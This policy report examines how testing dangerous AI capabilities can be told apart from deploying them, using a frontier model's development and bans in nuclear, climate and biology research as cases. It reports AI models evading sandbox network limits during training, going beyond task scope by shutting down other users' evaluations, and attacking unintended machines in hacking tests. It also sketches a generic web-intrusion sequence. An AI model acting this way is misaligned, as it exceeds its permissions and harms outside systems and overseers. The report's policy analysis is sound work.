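# Why the line between testing and deploying dangerous AI capabilities is hard to draw

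## How an AI model moves from training to release

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a biological weapon. Many people who want to restrict such capabilities also want researchers to keep studying them, because defences depend on knowing what a model can do. A rule that serves both aims needs a line between studying a capability and deploying it. That line is hard to draw for AI, largely because of how companies build and deploy their models.

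This report is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company develops one over months, in roughly this order: pretraining, reinforcement learning, tests of what the model can do, use by the company's own staff, access for a few outside partners, and general release. Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of this process because its developer, the US company Anthropic, published several hundred pages about it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 but did not release it to the general public, mainly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic has since built stronger models.

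### Pretraining

In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and keeps adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The text for Mythos Preview came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability document that accompanied the model's announcement. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or, in Anthropic's usage, a "snapshot".

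At this point, only the developer's engineers can run the model, and it returns only text. The model can't access files, networks or money unless someone connects it to them. It also hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so protection depends on preventing theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model describes some of the security measures. A second employee must approve access to the weights, and network limits slow any attempt to copy the files, which total several terabytes. Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminals and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state attackers.

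Stopping at this stage means ending the training run. The company can still resume training from the last checkpoint a week or a year later, unless someone deletes it.

### Reinforcement learning

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but is poor at carrying out tasks. Developers improve this largely through reinforcement learning. They place the model in a task setting called an environment, such as a folder of broken code with a set of automatic checks. The model tries to fix the code, the checks produce a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which accounts for a growing share of progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. A restriction that covered only pretraining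 would therefore miss part of the process that produces dangerous capabilities.

The model also begins to act at this stage, running commands and editing files inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. How well the sandbox isolates the model depends on its configuration. Anthropic found that in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and reached the internet, each time to find a shortcut through its task. The company learned this from an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, a form of monitoring that does not block actions as they happen.

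Stopping reinforcement learning freezes the model's weights at the level of skill it has reached. A developer could instead remove one kind of training environment, such as hacking exercises, and continue with the rest. That may not achieve much, because a model trained to repair code probably also learns much of what it takes to break it.

### Testing checkpoints

Developers begin testing a model before its training is finished. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score any of them reached. Trials with human experts take longer, so the company ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on the automated scores to argue that this snapshot's abilities were comparable to the finished model's. Anthropic also uses its risk assessments to decide, among other things, whether and how to continue training.

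A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. The simplest kind in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise. A tester sets up a practice machine, such as a small web server, leaves a flaw in it, and puts a secret string of characters (the "flag") in a file that an ordinary visitor cannot open. The tester gives the model a second machine in the same sandbox, the server's address, and an instruction to find the flag. The model probes the server, reads the replies, guesses at the flaw, and writes code to exploit it. If the code fails, the model tries something else, until it opens the file or uses up its allowance of text. A script then checks whether the string the model submits matches the flag. Nobody has to judge how good the attack was, because the model could hardly have produced the right string without getting in.

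Testers repeat the exercise and count successes. Anthropic began doing this in February 2025 with Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges. Fourteen months later, it reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts, and concluded that the set had become too easy to be informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used harder challenges. On expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 linked steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

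In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed that simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second one that no earlier model had completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The two checkpoints shared a name but had different weights and produced different results, so anyone drafting a rule about "Mythos Preview" would have to specify which checkpoint it covers.

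A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the model may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the tester may have given it poor tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied specialised tools, studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts. It also let the model reason at length in most tests and, where necessary, used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

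Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from doing harm in use: trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitoring. Developers increasingly layer them across training, release and the period afterwards so that one failure does not undo the rest, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). For testing, developers deliberately remove some of those layers. Outside organisations also test models this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes them testing unreleased models "with reduced cyber safeguards", while the models Anthropic releases to the public carry filters. A tester may therefore use a less restricted version than any customer will. Protection then depends mostly on the sandbox, and in 2026 some tests got past it to real systems.

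Cancelling the tests would leave the weights exactly as they were. The company would simply know less about them.

### Internal use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al., Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) describes weeks or months of internal use before release as the norm at frontier companies. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release.

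Anthropic had previously given staff access to a model snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Early signs of Mythos Preview's strength worried the company, so it added a 24-hour hold. During the hold, only a small group could use the model while specialists ran about a dozen quick checks. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from staff to see how the model would respond. In another, security staff tested whether it could be induced to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the hold.

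From then on, staff used the model for research, for training other models and for security, on tasks that could last hours or a day, sometimes with little human involvement. It could use the company's computing resources and occasionally had fairly sensitive internal access, but it could not manage the settings that determine who has access to what. People reviewed its code before it entered shared codebases, and the most autonomous uses ran either in a sandbox or under a filter that could block actions. For the rest, Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring after the fact. An older model screened most sessions in which the new one acted as an agent, and researchers read about 50 of the flagged sessions each week.

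Internal use was also the most revealing test. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which, in Anthropic's words, "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed how it trained the model several times in response. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all the similar evaluations that other users were running. It is hard to say whether that researcher was studying Mythos Preview or using it, because the unfinished model was helping to run the company's tests and its mistakes became evidence about the model.

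The company could easily end internal use by revoking its staff's access, but doing so would hurt it commercially. In a staff survey, Anthropic's technical employees estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as they would be with no AI. Anthropic did not think its research had sped up by anything close to that much, but the estimate gives a sense of what the company would lose by stopping. Stopping would also have cut off the source of information that revealed the model's worst behavior.

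Some models are never released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 refers to a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that will be for internal use only. A rule that took effect at release would not apply to that model.

### Partners and the public

A few outside pilot users had early versions of Mythos Preview before the announcement. In April, Anthropic expanded access to roughly 50 organisations, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners did not receive the weights. They sent requests to a hosted copy, for instance through an Amazon cloud service open only to approved organisations (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). What the model could reach depended on what each partner connected it to, which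 was mostly the partner's own software. Filters monitored for misuse of the model's hacking skills but did not block it, because blocking would have hindered defenders. Anthropic could stop a partner simply by withdrawing its access.

Anthropic released a model in this class for general use on June 9, 2026, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version was Claude Fable 5, while vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that they have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and hand them to a weaker model. Any customer can run Fable 5 and connect it to their own files and accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page confirms that the latest versions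 still use one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. The weights behind the public product therefore contain the dangerous capability, and the filters are what keep the public from using it.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government first allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and that Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 1. A suspension like this works because customers reach the model through servers that the company and its cloud providers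 control. No order could have recalled copies of the weights if Anthropic had published them.

Laws and companies define "deployment" differently, so Mythos Preview's deployment could have begun at any of several points. The model reached the internet during training, broke into practice machines as a test, worked for Anthropic's staff while the company was still adjusting its weights, and then searched partners' software for real flaws. A rule that forbids deploying a dangerous capability but permits studying it would need to specify which of these steps it forbids.

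## How bans in other fields separate study from use

Governments and scientists in several other fields have tried to stop one use of a dangerous technology while allowing research on it. Some of their rules are treaties, and others are little more than published requests. These rules rely on a physical difference between the research and the event people fear, and a similar rule for AI would need an equivalent. For nuclear explosions, climate engineering and edited human embryos, the difference is large, so most study can continue. In parts of biology there is almost no difference, because an experiment could itself start an epidemic, so the rules there restrict research.

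### Nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. In Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The wording resembles that of a 1963 treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Article I doesn't mention research, design or computing, and it doesn't define an explosion. The main nuclear powers read it as a "zero-yield" rule, which forbids tests that set off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

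A ban on nuclear explosions still leaves room for a good deal of study, because engineers can test plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split leads on average to more than one further split, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it grows fast enough to explode. If the average is below one, the reaction dies out. In a subcritical experiment, engineers set off chemical explosives against a piece of plutonium that is too small, or too lightly compressed, to sustain a reaction, and they measure how the metal deforms. The United States runs these experiments in tunnels in Nevada. Its weapons laboratories use the results to improve computer simulations, which they check against records of the more than one thousand nuclear tests the country conducted before it stopped in 1992.

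Critics have objected to this exemption for opposite reasons. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996, partly because countries with advanced laboratories could keep improving their weapons without exploding any. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents doubted that simulation could keep ageing warheads reliable. Both complaints have some merit, since simulation is probably good enough to maintain a design that engineers have already tested but much less convincing for a radically new one.

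Seismometers around the world can detect a full-sized nuclear explosion, but they may miss one that releases only as much nuclear energy as a few kilograms of ordinary explosive. The US State Department has accused Russia of running tests that broke the zero-yield standard, and Russia denies it. The word "test" is also ambiguous. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

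The treaty won't take effect until all 44 listed states with nuclear power or research reactors ratify it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Several, including the United States and China, have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most countries have still behaved as if the treaty were in force. From 1999 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion.

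### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is large, deliberate intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until it has an adequate scientific basis and governments have properly considered the risks. The parties to this treaty include nearly every country, but not the United States. The decision is guidance for governments and is not legally binding.

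The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* exempts some research from its restrictions on geoengineering. An exempt study must be small, take place in "a controlled setting", be necessary to gather specific scientific data, and follow a thorough assessment of its possible environmental effects. It must also comply with Article 3 of the convention, which makes states responsible for environmental damage beyond their borders.

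The exemption makes sense because cooling depends on how much material is in the air. A few kilograms of particles have no measurable effect on the climate. Measurable cooling would take millions of tonnes a year, delivered by a fleet of aircraft that other countries would almost certainly notice.

It is less clear whether an outdoor experiment can count as "controlled". ETC Group (2010), a campaign organisation that opposes geoengineering, argued soon after the decision that computer modelling would qualify but virtually no open field trial could. Harvard researchers planned a balloon experiment that would have released at most about two kilograms of mineral dust. In 2021 they called off a first flight over Sweden, which would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups. They abandoned the project in 2024. So political opposition stopped a study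 that posed almost no physical risk, largely because opponents saw it as a step towards use.

A 2008 decision under the same convention had already led to a dispute over where research could happen. It allowed small studies of ocean fertilisation, but only "within coastal waters" (quoted in ETC Group, 2024). Ocean fertilisation means adding nutrients to seawater so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2009, a German-Indian team spread iron over a 300-square-kilometre patch of the open Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped, but the research ministry let it go ahead.

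A small release isn't necessarily research, either. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released a few grams of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, less than many scientists would want for an experiment, and later sold "cooling credits". A trial small enough to be harmless also can't show how rainfall would change on a cooler planet, which is one of the main things governments would want to know.

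There is little evidence on whether the 2010 exemption has worked. In 2013, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments what they had done to apply the decision, and three parties sent information. The convention's later decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, notes that very few had responded and asks the others to do so.

### Edited human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Such changes are heritable, meaning the girls can pass them on to their own children. Four months later, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis et al., 2019) asked governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use of the technique for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public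 notice and weighed the scientific and ethical issues. The signatories came from seven countries and included two pioneers of the editing method.

Their proposal exempted laboratory research as long as nobody transferred an edited embryo to a uterus. It also exempted editing non-reproductive cells to treat patients, since patients don't pass those changes on to their children.

An embryo in a dish cannot grow into a child unless someone transfers it to a uterus. That takes a willing patient and a fertility clinic, which governments can license and inspect, so pregnancy is an unusually clear boundary. But research and clinical embryos can be identical, and the same skills produce both. The exemption therefore lets scientists develop the whole method up to the transfer.

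He Jiankui took that step in secret, against a clear scientific consensus. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who thought a moratorium would not have deterred him, and they were probably right. But a moratorium might still influence the hospitals, funders and investors that a less secretive project would depend on. In 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, a US start-up, for research on editing embryos. The company promised to establish safety before trying to create a child. The same year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on clinical use.

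### Recombinant DNA and laboratory containment

Biologists had no equally clear step to forbid in work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy a foreign gene. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The committee feared that altered gut bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Other molecular biology could continue. The pause was voluntary, but laboratories appear to have respected it.

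Since the hazard lay in the organism that the experiment created, researchers needed some assurance that it would stay inside the laboratory, not just an instruction to study it without releasing it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to work out the conditions for resuming the experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

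| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat than the original | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
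| Moderate | A real chance of producing an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room so that air flows in, weakened host organisms |
| High | Possible severe harm to staff, the public or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The most original part of the plan was to put foreign DNA into weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, using carrier DNA that could not move to other microbes. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and to allow lighter physical precautions once researchers had shown that a host was weak enough. They also warned that physical barriers and careful procedure could reduce the chance of escape but never remove it.

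The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" described some experiments as too dangerous for any laboratory of the time. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into conditions of funding. Laboratories today use a related scale of biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, often on an open bench. Level 2 is for agents that can cause disease and pose a moderate risk to staff and the public, such as salmonella. Level 3 is for tuberculosis and other serious infections that people can inhale. Air flows into the laboratory, and staff open samples only inside safety cabinets. Level 4 is for viruses such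 as Ebola. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or reach into gas-tight cabinets through fixed gloves.

Laboratories also have to report failures. Under the current US guidelines, which NIH (2026) summarises, an institution must notify NIH immediately of an overt exposure at biosafety level 2, and of an overt or potential exposure at levels 3 and 4. It has 30 days to report other significant problems. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, whether or not they are genetically modified. The comment period closed in October 2026.

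Recombinant DNA proved far less dangerous than many had feared. NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin that companies made using large vats of bacteria. Admirers of Asilomar point out that its organisers had planned to start strict and loosen the rules as evidence came in. Critics object that scientists who wanted to resume their own work set the conditions for doing so, and that the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda. Both points can be true, and the outcome doesn't show that the same approach would have worked for a worse hazard.

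### Making pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In 2011 two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The teams wanted to know whether the dangerous form could exist, and a weakened virus would not have answered that question.

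In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Scientists could generally continue testing naturally occurring strains. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

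The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a review committee examine such proposals before funding them. Critics complained that the committee saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, because funding agencies first had to recognise that a project needed review. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous work in the meantime. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that the research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and could cause one through a leak. Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines for new rules had passed and there were signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

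The July 2026 replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal money for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include easier transmission, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. If a project merely could lead to one of these outcomes, an independent body must first check that its plan avoids them. Because scientists can't always predict where an experiment will go, a researcher whose work may have come to meet the policy's definition must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

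The policy exempts work done on a computer, so researchers may build models and even design new biological agents unless a foreign person or institution on a US list of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the agent. The exemption reflects the fact that a file can't infect anyone, but someone else could still build the agent from the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology and did not call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects.

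Scientists disagree about whether the new line is in the right place and whether researchers can tell where it is. Some who favour tighter regulation worry that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts warn the limits could weaken preparation for outbreaks. The vagueness was partly deliberate, because earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, which are easy to apply but miss anything new. Under the 2026 policy, researchers judge the likely outcome of their work instead.

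The policy also applies only where federal money is involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that privately funded research generally falls outside US biosafety policy unless it involves certain listed agents, and the 2026 policy states that stopping the work nationwide would take legislation. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. Projects that NIH had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

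### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have asked for a much stricter line around mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, have evolved to recognise the natural forms, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals, crops and soil with little to stop it.

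In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that mirror organisms should not be created, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerged that they posed no extraordinary danger. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes the passage. The scientists thus rejected Asilomar's solution of using weakened hosts. That solution is reassuring if an occasional escape would be tolerable, but they thought the escape of a mirror organism might be irreversible.

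They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules. A mirror protein can't reproduce, and it can make a longer-lasting drug because the body breaks it down slowly. Scientists can also use such molecules to study the danger without creating it. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK policy organisation, is among the groups funding tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work.

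The difficult cases lie between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell. Ribosomes assemble proteins in every cell, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much easier to manufacture. It would also bring a mirror bacterium closer, because the ribosome is one of the hardest parts to make. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just before the bad outcome, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell.

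Some researchers think the alarm about mirror bacteria has gone too far. The biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 article from MIT Technology Review, he is among those who call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Perrin's evidence comes from short proteins, and a whole bacterium that multiplies could behave quite differently. Finding out would require making one, which almost everybody wants to prevent.

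No binding international ban on mirror life exists. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Under the 2026 US policy, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it can't receive federal funding. Advisers to the UN Secretary-General want countries to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, according to the United Nations University. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend where to set limits. WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away, so countries have some time to negotiate.

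### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons try to separate legitimate uses of a material from prohibited ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep enough anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tank full of it would be hard to justify. The ban covers development but doesn't mention research, so countries must decide for themselves where research ends and development begins.

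The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same approach and adds a limit on quantity. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of nerve agents and other chemicals on the convention's strictest list, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most protective work must take place at a single small facility that international inspectors can visit. The limit is useful because a military attack takes tonnes of nerve agent, while testing a gas mask takes very little. It offers less protection against assassination, as the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, showed.

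Quantity matters much less in biology because microbes multiply. A country could keep a vial for vaccine research and grow enough for a weapon within weeks. Its equipment wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since vaccine makers use fermenters too. The distinction then depends mostly on purpose, which outsiders can't see. After joining the convention, the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian biotechnology organisation. The treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised this weakness again in December 2026.

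An honest defensive programme can be hard to tell from an offensive one. Testing whether a vaccine works against a modified strain requires having the strain, and learning how far a bomb would spread bacteria requires building something like the bomb. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs and tested it with harmless material, and that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. US officials considered the projects defensive, though they would probably have been suspicious if another government had done the same. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the treaty, which bans devices designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes, even in small numbers.

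### What a study exemption needs

The least troubling option is for researchers to study something weaker than the real thing, such as plutonium that can't sustain a chain reaction. This helps only if the results carry over. American weapons scientists can check their simulations against data from decades of real explosions. Nobody has data on mirror infections, so serious scientists can look at the same limited evidence and disagree about whether the danger exists.

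When a study needs the real hazard and no substitute will do, researchers have to contain it. The containment has to suit the hazard, and society has to be able to recover when it fails. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through faulty drains at a high-security laboratory site in Pirbright, England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The authorities ended the outbreak within about two months by killing livestock and restricting movement. Society might have no comparable way to recover from the escape of a new human virus that spread through the air.

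Keeping a study small limits the danger when harm grows with quantity, as it does for nerve gas and for particles in the stratosphere, but not when the thing being studied can copy itself. Asilomar's 10-litre limit reduced the chance of a spill, but even a drop would have been dangerous if it contained an organism that could thrive outside the laboratory.

An exemption based on purpose needs a visible act that marks the change from study to use, such as transferring an embryo or filling thousands of shells with nerve agent. Researchers' intentions are not visible in this way, so a rule that depends on them requires inspectors or a great deal of trust.

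None of these conditions limits the spread of what researchers learn. An exempt experiment can produce a method that others use without the original precautions. The 2026 US pathogen policy partly addresses this by counting hazardous information among the harms that can get a project prohibited. Applied strictly, that rule would prohibit some of the research the other exemptions were meant to allow.

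## Why testing an AI model is not a simulation

When American weapons scientists simulate a nuclear explosion, a computer calculates how the plutonium would compress and how much energy it would release. A mistake in the program can make those numbers wrong but can't cause a nuclear explosion, so a ban on explosions can safely allow simulations.

To test an AI model, testers load its actual weights onto chips and run it. If the model can break into computer systems, a system with that ability is running for as long as the test lasts. The nearest equivalent to a simulated explosion would be a forecast, in which researchers estimate a model's abilities from its training compute or from the results of other models, without running it. Researchers make such forecasts, but so far they use them to supplement tests, not to replace them.

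### The same attack on two servers

When a model works as an agent, a program takes the commands the model writes, runs them on a computer and returns the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that in a capture-the-flag exercise, those commands are real offensive steps, such as exploiting a security flaw.

Suppose a tester sets up a practice server at the address 10.0.0.5, and a company happens to run the same software, with the same mistakes in its setup, at 203.0.113.5. An attack on either might go like this:

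1. The model scans the server to see which services respond, and finds a website.
2. It requests some pages and notices that one of them loads documents by file name.
3. It replaces the file name with a path that leads out of the documents folder, and the server returns a settings file.
4. It finds a password in the settings file, tries it on the server's login service, and gets in because an administrator used the same password twice.
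5. It opens the file it came for.

On the practice server that file contains the flag, and on the company's server it might contain customer records. The commands are the same except for the address. The model needs no extra skill for the real attack, and its weights are the same. The company might have fixed the flaw or have staff who would notice the intrusion, but that depends on the company's defences, not the model.

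A practice attack is harmless when the sandbox has no route to the public internet. If there is a route, the same commands can reach real systems, and the model may not know that it exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

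### What changes at release

Quite a lot does differ between a test and a general release, though none of it is in the weights.

| | Typical hacking test | General release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | A sandbox with practice targets, sometimes with internet access | Whatever files, accounts and networks customers connect |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or switched off | Switched on for the public |
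| Number of copies | Enough to repeat each task many times | Enough to serve all customers at once |
| Running time | Until the model succeeds or reaches a preset limit | As long as customers keep paying |
| Instructions | From testers, who tell the model to attack | From anyone with an account, mostly for ordinary work |

These differences greatly affect how much harm a model can do. A company can also change them without any further training, and some, such as the number of copies, separate testing from release less sharply than one might expect. AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 only 43 times in one hacking evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But when Anthropic looked for signs of internet access in its own records, it searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and related work. If something went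 wrong in only one run in a million, that many transcripts would contain nearly 500 cases.

The risk of theft depends even less on release. Someone who steals the weights can run them with any permissions, for any length of time and without the developer's filters. A company can end the risk from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but a thief could still take the stored weights. For that reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes training as much harder to reverse than internal use or release.

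A safeguard filter that blocks hacking requests would also block a hacking test, so testers would measure the filter instead of the model's hacking ability. They therefore switch the filter off, which Anthropic calls standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

So a single run of a hacking test can be more dangerous than a typical customer's session with the same model. The total risk of misuse is still likely to be greater after release, because many more people have access and some will look for ways around the filters. Testers do leave the safeguards on when they want to know how well those safeguards work.

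Rules about which targets are allowed offer limited protection. AISI checked whether models stayed within the scope of its hacking tests and found that every model it examined sometimes tried to go beyond that scope. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. None had been prompted to cheat, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

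### Realism and containment

The obvious response is to isolate the model as completely as possible, but isolation usually makes the test less like the conditions testers are trying to learn about.

A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and rent servers, so AISI gave the models in its hacking tests internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After some of the models used that access against real people in July 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran, and by October it could resume most of the work. Testing a model without internet access is safer, but it may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who is online.

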